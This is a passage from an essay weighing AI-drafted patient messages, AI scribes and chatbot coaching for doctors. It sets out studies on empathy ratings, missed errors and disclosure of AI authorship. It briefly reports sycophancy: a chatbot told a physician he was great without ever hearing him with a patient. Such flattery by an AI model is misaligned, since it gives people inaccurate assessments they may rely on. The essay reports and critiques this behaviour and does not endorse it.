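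The study is more informative about what the drafts contained. When three small models were given minimal instructions, 94 percent of their drafts expressed empathy, compared with 85 percent of clinicians' replies. But only 2 percent of the drafts included questions about symptoms, compared with 36 percent of the clinicians' replies, and 5 percent included questions about medications, compared with 30 percent. The researchers had paid some of the clinicians to write ideal answers, so everyday replies probably contain fewer questions. Special training raised the models' figures to 29 percent for symptoms and 20 percent for medications.

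In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply suggesting that the medication might call for a change in diet. The physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

### What patients actually received

Some physicians at UC San Diego found the tone of the drafts "overly nice". Others liked it, one because "it makes me feel better sending it" and another because it added empathy "without me taking time to type it all out".

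Two exchanges published by Tai-Seale and colleagues show how physicians used the AI's drafts. In one, a patient about to travel had asked about a higher dose of a weight-loss drug. The physician kept the draft's opening pleasantries and its closing line, "Safe travels to Thailand", but replaced the advice with a question about how the patient felt about the dose and its side effects. In the other, the physician kept only the sentence saying she was glad the patient's knee had improved, and dropped a suggestion to consider an x-ray. This division of work, in which the model writes the courtesies and the physician handles the medical content, is sensible and fits Lee's theory that busy doctors leave the courtesies out.

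But courtesy is only part of empathy. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, a study of AI replies to primary care messages, counted rapport-building as a strength in 51.1 percent of 139 replies to general questions, but counted responding to emotion as a strength in 5.7 percent and as a limitation in 7.2 percent. Doctors may not give much weight to the difference between building rapport and responding to emotion when they rate drafts. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024), 16 primary care physicians rated AI drafts as more empathetic than staff replies, although the drafts were longer and harder to read.

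Tai-Seale (2025), in *Automated Response Technology Integrated into EMR and Patient-Physician Communication*, presented several harder cases. In one, a patient called Caroline in the slides wrote that her mother had attempted suicide and asked what treatment to expect, how to support her father, and whether she should go back on medication herself. GPT-4 drafted a reply that expressed sympathy about her mother and gave brief, general answers to her questions. The clinic didn't send it, and Caroline instead received a form letter that opened with a hope that the message found her well and asked her to call about "your symptoms". Two days later a nurse wrote to say how sorry she was, explained how Caroline could get care while out of state, and gave her the number of a crisis line. GPT-4's draft was much better than the form letter but worse than the nurse's reply.

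Another patient, Deborah, wrote that she had severe anxiety and depression and was developing "bad thoughts". The system produced no draft, and the first reply she got was again a form letter, with reminders about photo ID and copayments. Then a nurse asked whether she was having suicidal thoughts and was in a safe place. The slides also show a more recent model's answer to Deborah's message. It called her feelings understandable and advised her to discuss medication with her therapist, who had already suggested it, but it didn't ask about the bad thoughts. GPT-4's critique of Meg's doctor had the same gap. Tai-Seale chose these cases as illustrations, not as a representative sample, and she concluded that newer drafts seem more valuable to clinicians.

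Lee asked Longhurst whether he was "absolutely convinced and certain" that patients benefited from the warmer tone. Longhurst said he was, and cited the length of the replies. UC San Diego had announced the 2024 results under the headline *Study Reveals AI Enhances Physician Patient Communication*. But the study measured time, message length and physicians' opinions, and Tai-Seale and colleagues left it to future studies to find out whether patients notice or appreciate the difference.

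### Mistakes that got through

Longhurst reported very few hallucinations and said the drafts sometimes taught doctors something. One draft mentioned a California helpline to a patient who was thinking of giving up marijuana. The doctor had never heard of the helpline, looked it up, and found that it existed.

That doctor checked. To test how reliably doctors do so, Joshua Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and only one dealt with all four. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that the physicians submitted 35 to 45 percent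 of the flawed drafts unedited. Ninety percent of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

Doctors may take less care in a simulation than with their own patients, but those in the simulation also had no full inbox to get through. One physician at UC San Diego worried about "inaccuracies that I may miss due to busy workload". *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always needed to edit drafts before sending them. This is only partly reassuring, because a doctor can trim the pleasantries and add a personal line without noticing that a warning is missing.

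### Paperwork and attention

Longhurst said that a busy primary care clinician spends one to two hours on work after clinic, but only about 15 minutes of that on patients' messages. Most of the rest goes into notes. Lee's claim that AI can give doctors time to be present therefore depends mainly on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note.

The results for scribes are better than those for message drafts, but uneven. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) describes a study in which Lukac and colleagues compared two scribes with doctors' usual ways of writing notes. Both scribes improved some measures of burnout, but the effect on time was mixed and both produced clinically significant inaccuracies.

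*Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* combined 17 studies of AI documentation tools and found a clear overall reduction in time, even after counting time spent editing. But the results differed greatly between studies and were skewed in a way that can arise when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Some studies used fictional cases. The American Society of Nephrology's statement, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, reports that scribes saved only a few minutes a day in early studies.

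A few minutes saved each day would hardly be noticeable when spread over all of a doctor's patients. Kohane told Microsoft Research in 2025 that he had never seen doctors adopt a technology faster than AI note-taking. He said they liked it because they could "actually look at their patients instead of looking at the terminal", not because it saved time.

This argument is better than the one in the book because it doesn't require hospitals to let doctors keep the time they save. Shaywitz objects that hospitals will just schedule more patients, but a doctor with a packed afternoon can still look up from the keyboard. The evidence so far comes largely from doctors' own impressions. *Artificial intelligence in primary care*, a review, reports that scribes let clinicians turn their attention back to patients, but describes the gains in workflow as perceived. Burnout scores and the time doctors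 spend on notes can't show whether patients got more attention. That would take recordings of consultations or answers from patients.

### Practicing hard conversations

AI drafts and scribes do some of a doctor's writing. Another claim is that AI can coach doctors to talk better. Jonathan Chen, a physician and computer scientist at Stanford, explored this through a conversation that many doctors dread, about whether to give a feeding tube to a patient with advancing dementia. *Can AI Deliver Compassion?* (Handler, 2024) describes how he asked a chatbot to play the clinician while he played a worried relative.

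The chatbot did the counseling and Chen played the relative. This can teach a doctor something, since few doctors get to hear such counseling from the family's side, but it mainly tests the chatbot. To practice, a doctor would have to swap roles and have the chatbot play the relative. Chen came away hoping for this kind of training, in which doctors rehearse "high-stakes conversations in a low-stakes environment" and do better with the next real person. Nobody scored his performance before or after, and nobody scored Moore's conversation with his friend.

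A good score in training would not show that practicing with a chatbot helps patients. A student who practices this way and then does well with an actor has learned what examiners reward. Real relatives interrupt, misunderstand, get angry at the wrong person, or sit in silence, and the doctor may have been awake for twenty hours. A trial would have to follow the trained doctors back to the ward and survey the families they spoke to.

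Kokita and colleagues found high ratings for doctor-revised drafts, which the doctors wrote with the AI draft in front of them. This supports using AI as a co-writer, but it doesn't show whether those doctors would speak any differently to their next patient in person.

Drafts can also coach doctors in a more modest way, by reminding them to be kind. Longhurst said clinicians had told him this happens, and Sarah Preum, one of the Dartmouth researchers, suggests using AI to "nudge" doctors toward showing more understanding. Longhurst also finds the drafts useful when a patient has sent an abusive message and the doctor's first instinct is to respond the same way. The coaching effect is plausible and would be easy to test. If the reminders work as training, doctors who have used drafts for several months should write warmer messages when they work without one.

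### What Lee and his co-authors made of it

Lee, Goldberg and Kohane discussed the early interviews in the 2025 podcast series, including whether AI saves doctors time. Kohane said it wasn't clear that AI drafts save any time if doctors review them as they are supposed to. Goldberg had heard from several doctors that AI notes cut down their evening work, including one who could now go home and be with their children, but she didn't think the question was settled. She credited Lee with predicting that the first major uses would be in the back office. Lee had concluded after talking to Longhurst that message drafting was "not yet a big timesaver".

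Goldberg and Lee were less careful about empathy. Goldberg said that multiple studies had shown patients responding better to AI, which overstates the evidence, because few studies had asked patients and their answers were mixed. At the end of the episode with Longhurst, Lee attributed the empathy ratings in the Ayers study to patients, but clinicians gave those ratings.

Lee did say they had missed sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter and agree. The book opens with Davinci3 scolding him, so the opposite problem seemed more likely at the time. Kohane recalled fierce arguments with the early model about biology, which he said made him trust it more. Goldberg wondered whether some flattery might be useful in medicine, where much of the work is persuading patients to do what is good for them.

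Agreeableness would be much less useful in a coach. A doctor who asks how a difficult conversation went needs to hear about the question he or she failed to ask, and an agreeable model may leave it out. Moore's chatbot told him he was a great physician, although it had never heard him talk to his friend.

Kohane also repeated his warning against mistaking a good bedside manner for good medicine. He learned in medical school that some doctors are popular because they are empathetic, not because they are the best. He said that this kind of empathy may be "more of a signaled virtue than an actual virtue".

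## Objections to using a machine's words of comfort

Suppose a woman dies in intensive care, and two days later her family write to the doctor who treated her. They ask whether she was in pain and whether they should have brought her in sooner. The doctor pastes their message into a language model, reads the reply, changes a few words and signs it. The reply doesn't mention the model, and the family find it kind.

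Kokita and colleagues tested something close to this, and their raters preferred the AI drafts that doctors had revised. But the raters did not know who or what had written each answer, and several of the objections to the doctor's conduct depend on whether the reader knows this.

### A model does not care

Grieving people want someone to care about their loss, and a language model cares about nobody, so the family got only an imitation of the care they wanted. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) summarize the argument that a system with no emotional life can't share a person's feelings or want to relieve their suffering, so its expressions of empathy are fake and, some critics say, deceptive. Sian Tsuei, who advises Canadian medical bodies on AI, describes a similar view in Harvard Griffin GSAS's *Will Medical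 AI Do More Harm Than Good?*, in which empathy also means being willing to do something about the other person's trouble.

Wenger and colleagues' experiments suggest that people want more than the right words. In the first, participants imagined painful events, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. Each time, they chose whether to draw a response from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", and the labels were accurate. Across four studies, the last of which used participants' own experiences, people chose the human deck more often. Yet when they picked the AI deck, they rated its responses higher and felt more heard. People who like AI may have picked that deck more often, which would raise its ratings, but the overall preference for the human deck is harder to explain this way.

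The philosophical essay *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* rejects the idea that empathy's value depends solely on how the recipient regards its source. A parent's empathy is valuable even to a child who doubts it, and therapy can help people who distrust therapists. But the parent does empathize, so the example shows that real empathy can help someone who doubts it, not that an imitation is worth as much to someone who believes in it.

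A better reply is that a doctor who sends a machine's words can still be acting out of care, just as someone can when picking out a printed sympathy card. The family wrote to a person, who read their message, looked for a good answer and judged this one fit to send.

Doctors also borrow words all the time. In a 2024 essay, The Salt Lake Tribune's *I’m a doctor. ChatGPT’s bedside manner is better than mine*, which first ran in the New York Times, the emergency physician Jonathan Reisman describes how he learned his. In his third year of medical school, a teacher played a patient waiting for the result of a breast biopsy, and the students took turns telling her it was cancer. They worked from a list of rules: get to the point fairly quickly, say "cancer" and not "adenocarcinoma", then pause, and don't say "I'm sorry", but consider a line that begins "I wish". Reisman expected to hate this but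 found that the script made the moment feel more human. He has since recited versions of it to scores of patients, and he is most eager to use it when the prognosis is worst.

The line ChatGPT gave Greg Moore for his friend, "I wish there were more and better treatments", follows the same formula. It would be odd to accept the line from a teacher but object to it from a chatbot.

The objection is therefore strongest against replacing the doctor, since nobody who cares would then be involved. When the machine only assists, the objection is stronger the less attention the doctor pays, because a doctor who sends a draft unread adds only a signature.

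### Following the script, or looking up

Reisman generalizes from his script, writing that it doesn't matter whether doctors feel compassion and that "it only matters if they act like it". Since a model can follow the formulas too, he no longer thinks bedside manner makes his job safe. The physician Robert Wachter similarly says in KevinMD's *Gradually then suddenly* (2026) that AI has no empathy but "can fake empathy like the best doctor."

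Chida (2026), in *The Most Important Thing AI Can't Do in Medicine*, gives the best case against using a machine's words of comfort. Natasha Chida runs the internal medicine residency at Johns Hopkins Hospital. As a student, she saw a patient with abdominal pain and constipation and proudly reported irritable bowel syndrome. Her supervisor asked the patient the same questions, noticed that she was looking at the ground, and gently told her that she seemed worried. The patient eventually said that her sister had just been diagnosed with stage 4 colon cancer and that she was afraid she had it too. They talked for 15 minutes, although the likely diagnosis was still irritable bowel syndrome.

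Chida argues that AI reasons well with what it receives but "cannot decide what deserves attention before data exist." Good doctors are curious about the patient, and this leads them to information nobody has offered. Reisman's script reminds a doctor to pause after giving the diagnosis, but the doctor still has to notice what the patient does during it.

"Cannot" may be too strong. Tsuei says Google's AMIE system takes a patient's history better than primary care physicians do, and Chida accepts that AI can process human expressions. She also admits that many doctors no longer have time to look, and that AI could "probably" replace the ones who only ask questions and announce plans. Still, comparing written replies can't test her claim, because those replies answer questions that somebody has already put into words, and Chida's patient had not mentioned her sister. This is a reason not to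 replace doctors, but a doctor could still use a draft for the letter afterwards.

### Not telling the family

The family believe that the doctor found these words for them. The doctor knows they believe this, and knows that it is false and that the truth might matter to them. Staying silent therefore deceives them, even if every sentence in the message is accurate. Davinci3 produced much the same warning about impersonating Kohane, and Lee, as a patient, was uneasy about the idea.

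Saying nothing about AI's role in a message may create a false belief, despite the reply that nobody expects doctors to compose every sentence they send. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a late 2023 survey of 1,455 members of Duke University Health System's advisory panel, nearly all of whose members are current or former patients. Participants read replies to imagined messages about a refill, a drug's side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Physicians had written some of the replies and GPT-3.5 the others. The researchers attached an AI label, a human label or no label at random, so some labels were false. Satisfaction was no different with a human label than with none, which suggests that patients assume a human author unless someone tells them otherwise.

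Another objection is that telling patients a machine wrote the words would spoil the comfort. The Duke study measured this effect. Regardless of the label, participants rated GPT-3.5's text above human-written text, by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale and by 0.43 points for how cared for they felt. Replies labeled as AI-written scored 0.13 points lower for satisfaction than those labeled as human-written, and 0.09 lower than those with no label. The researchers found no sign that text and label interacted, so an honestly labeled AI reply should score about 0.17 points higher for satisfaction than an honestly labeled human one. The penalty for the AI label was no larger when the message concerned a possible cancer than when it concerned a medication refill, although none of the messages concerned a death.

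The label had a larger effect when Ruben and colleagues tested it on the old Reddit replies. ChatGPT's text averaged 3.65 for empathy when readers thought a physician had written it and 3.30 when they knew a chatbot had. The physicians' text averaged 2.58 when labeled as a physician's and 2.33 when labeled as a chatbot's. The highest rating therefore went to chatbot text falsely attributed to a physician. The analysis included only people who remembered the label, and about twice as many of them had seen the "physician" label as the "chatbot" label, perhaps because the "chatbot" label was easier to miss or disbelieve.

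Saying that a doctor was involved does not seem to help either. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people identical advice on topics such as quitting smoking and acid reflux, attributed to a physician, an AI, or both. Readers rated the advice as less empathetic and less reliable when the label mentioned AI, and the joint label did no better than the AI label. The differences in empathy were small, around a quarter of a standard deviation in the first experiment. In the second, whose participants matched the UK population, people were also less willing to follow advice with either AI label.

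Some of this may be a reaction to any mention of AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician's empathy at 4.00 when AI was not mentioned and at 3.80 when the physician used it only for administration. Other studies have found a weaker effect or none. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people felt equally heard by a human and an AI when both replies were correctly labelled. In the first experiment of *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), labels did not affect ratings of relationship advice, but 31 percent of participants failed a recall check, so many may not have registered the label.

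Reis and colleagues call the penalty a bias, which seems fair for ratings of reliability, because the advice was the same. But readers have a good reason to rate words of comfort lower when they come from AI. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked participants how likely a warm person would be to send a given message (W, from 1 to 9) and how likely a cold person would be (C), then calculated W/(W + C). A score of 0.5 means that the message is no evidence either way, and a score near 1 means that it is strong evidence of warmth. Participants who were told that AI had helped write the message treated an apology as weaker evidence of warmth and a message of blame as weaker evidence of coldness. In a second experiment, the AI label made senders of thanks and apologies seem less warm, but not senders of boasts and blame.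 Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same drop for condolences.

A doctor who hides a model's role in writing a condolence message can be accused of deception because the message is evidence about its sender as well as a comfort. The family may take the letter to mean that someone on the ward thought about their mother for ten minutes. The doctor then gets credit for a level of attention that may never have been given.

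Harlan Krumholz, who directs an outcomes research center at Yale, said in the Jordan News reprint that doctors keep quiet about such use because admitting it "would be admitting you don't know how to talk to patients." Their embarrassment is understandable, but they would have nothing to be embarrassed about if patients had no reason to care who found the words.

Cavalier and colleagues conclude that patients have a right to know where such messages come from, and that hiding the source would worsen an already unequal relationship. They also cite the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who objects that a bare notice will mean little to patients while a full explanation may overwhelm them. In the focus groups for *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, patients wanted AI-generated messages clearly distinguished from their clinicians' notes. In *Is More Perceived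 Empathy Better?*, Mishuris, Murray and Pandita (2026) want health systems to treat disclosure as "policy, not etiquette", which would at least spare individual doctors the confession that Krumholz describes.

The wording of a disclosure matters too. The Duke panel's favorite of five disclosures was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". That would be honest for a draft the doctor had reworked, but a second, smaller deception for the letter to the grieving family, in which the doctor changed a few words.

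This objection applies when patients don't know that a machine helped write the message, so disclosure answers it. Patients who know they are talking to a chatbot aren't misled about who wrote the message, though they might still be misled if it writes "I care about you". After a bereavement, the doctor can avoid the problem more simply by personally writing three plain sentences and leaving the model to explain how to get the medical records.

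### Kind and wrong

The family also asked a medical question, whether they should have brought her in sooner. Suppose the model replies that it would have made no difference, but there is evidence in her record that it might have. People tend to trust those who sound caring, even though a caring tone doesn't show that an answer is right, so the family may believe a false answer because it is kind.

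Kohane warned against mistaking a good bedside manner for good medical advice because, as he said in the Jordan News reprint, doctors who show that they are empathetic and good listeners earn more trust and respect. In the same article, Dev Dash, a data scientist at Stanford Health Care, said that he and his colleagues had run tests in which the replies were occasionally wrong and more often unhelpful or inconsistent. According to the article, such errors could make an already difficult conversation worse.

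Patients seem to be poor at spotting potentially harmful answers. Richter and colleagues describe a study by Armbruster and colleagues in which 64 patients rated answers to 100 real questions without knowing the source. GPT-4's answers averaged 4.18 out of 5 for empathy, and the physicians' answers averaged 2.70. According to Mishuris and colleagues, reviewers marked some of the AI answers as potentially harmful, yet patients rated those answers highly and could not tell them apart from the rest. Ruben and colleagues found that trust rose with empathy. Their readers trusted ChatGPT's text more than the physicians', and trusted it most when they believed a physician had written it.

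One answer is that human charm misleads patients just as easily. Another is that the models have improved since Dash spoke in 2023. In *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (Kolata, 2026), Krumholz says that AI's ability to diagnose is "already outpacing what physicians can do", though he advises one medical AI company and co-founded two others. A more accurate model's kind answers would be wrong less often, but readers would also get less practice at doubting them. The doctor's letter also depends on facts about one patient that the model may never have received.

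When AI assists a doctor, the doctor is supposed to catch the error. Mishuris and colleagues reply that this works only if the doctor has the knowledge, time, tools and incentive to catch what the patient can't. Otherwise, they write, oversight becomes "a rubber stamp". The simulation in which physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts suggests that they are right to worry. This objection applies to both uses of AI, but more strongly to replacement, where no doctor reads the answer. Labeling the reply as AI-written doesn't remove the objection, since a family can know that a model wrote the reply and still believe it.

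### Out of practice

Finding words for a bereaved family takes practice, and a doctor who leaves the job to a model gets less of it and will be less prepared to speak to a family in person. Jeffrey Linder, an internist at Northwestern, told Kolata, "The last thing you want is a stupid A.I.-dependent doctor". He was expressing a more general fear about doctors who let AI tell them what to do, not talking about condolence letters in particular.

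Doctors who use a machine's words of comfort could plausibly become worse at writing to patients unaided, or at talking to them. The studies at UC San Diego and Stanford did not test for either effect.

Doctors may also have less skill to lose than the objection implies. The Jordan News reprint mentions a study of doctors' conversations with the families of dying patients, which found that many were not empathetic. Douglas White, who directs a program on ethics in critical illness at the University of Pittsburgh, explained there that most doctors treat a patient's condition as a series of problems to solve and may miss what the family are feeling.

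Using a model can give doctors practice at these conversations or deprive them of it. Kolata reports that by February 2026, Jonathan Chen of Stanford was rehearsing his feeding-tube conversations in both roles, so he also had to find the doctor's words himself. He told her that this makes him uncomfortable because the chatbot is so good at it. A doctor who only signs drafts gets no such practice, and telling the family about the model doesn't help with that either. Replacing doctors in some of these conversations would leave them with even less practice for the rest.

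### Who gets the time

Shaywitz put the last objection to Lee at Harvard. Even if the model saves the doctor ten minutes, hospitals benefit from treating more people, so they will fill the time with another patient, and the next family will get no more time with the doctor than this one did.

In Harvard Magazine's *How to Care for Patients in AI-Driven Medicine* (July 2026), Arthur Kleinman, a Harvard psychiatrist and anthropologist, describes care as an exchange. Patients give doctors their trust and access to their stories, bodies and minds, and doctors return competent diagnosis and treatment. Good care also means being fully present and listening carefully. Health systems measure almost none of this and judge themselves largely by efficiency and profit. Kleinman doesn't predict that hospitals will fill the time AI saves with extra patients, but an organization that counts visits and not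 attention has an obvious reason to do so. As a precedent, he cites the electronic medical record, which was supposed to integrate care but in his view has largely succeeded only in improving billing.

Kleinman cared for his wife for a decade after she developed early Alzheimer's disease, cleaning, feeding and moving her. He says AI cannot replace that care, but he does not oppose the technology. He says it could take over tasks that get in the way of care, and might even measure how well clinicians communicate. The cardiologist Eric Topol is more hopeful. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (2026), he argues that relieving doctors of clerical work and screens could restore their presence during visits.

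Health Data Management's *Doctors disagree on whether AI’s time savings will reach patients* (2026) reports a November 2026 debate between two physicians who develop health AI. Carolyn Jasik of Verily Health expected AI to bring doctors closer to their patients. "What is the incentive for that?" asked Haider Warraich, a cardiologist who manages a program at the US health research agency ARPA-H. Jasik agreed that the way insurers and government pay for care is the problem. She foresaw a two-tier system in which some patients pay extra for a doctor's time, which would bring back bedside manner for those who can afford it.

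Leonard Berry and Shrihari Sridhar of Texas A&M and Rana Awdish of Henry Ford Health reply that none of this is inevitable. They argue that AI will amplify whatever an organization already values (summarized in Texas A&M Stories, *AI can make healthcare more efficient. But should it?*, 2026). Leaders can use it to speed up the "assembly line" or to give doctors back the capacity to be present. They recommend judging AI by trust and communication as well as by volume. This is true, but it doesn't answer Warraich's question of why a hospital would choose the slower option when nobody pays for it.

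A stronger reply is that it is not always bad for doctors to see more patients. Kohane told Kolata that when a new colleague asked him to recommend a primary care doctor in Boston, he could not find a practice that was accepting patients. Others in the article describe waits of up to six months. Someone waiting for an appointment benefits more if the doctor spends the ten minutes seeing them than talking longer with another patient.

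The objection applies whether the model assists or replaces the doctor, and it would apply to any tool that saved time. It undercuts a common excuse for the letter, that using the model leaves more time for the living, because the doctor may have no say in how the saved time is spent. It doesn't show that the doctor wronged the grieving family.
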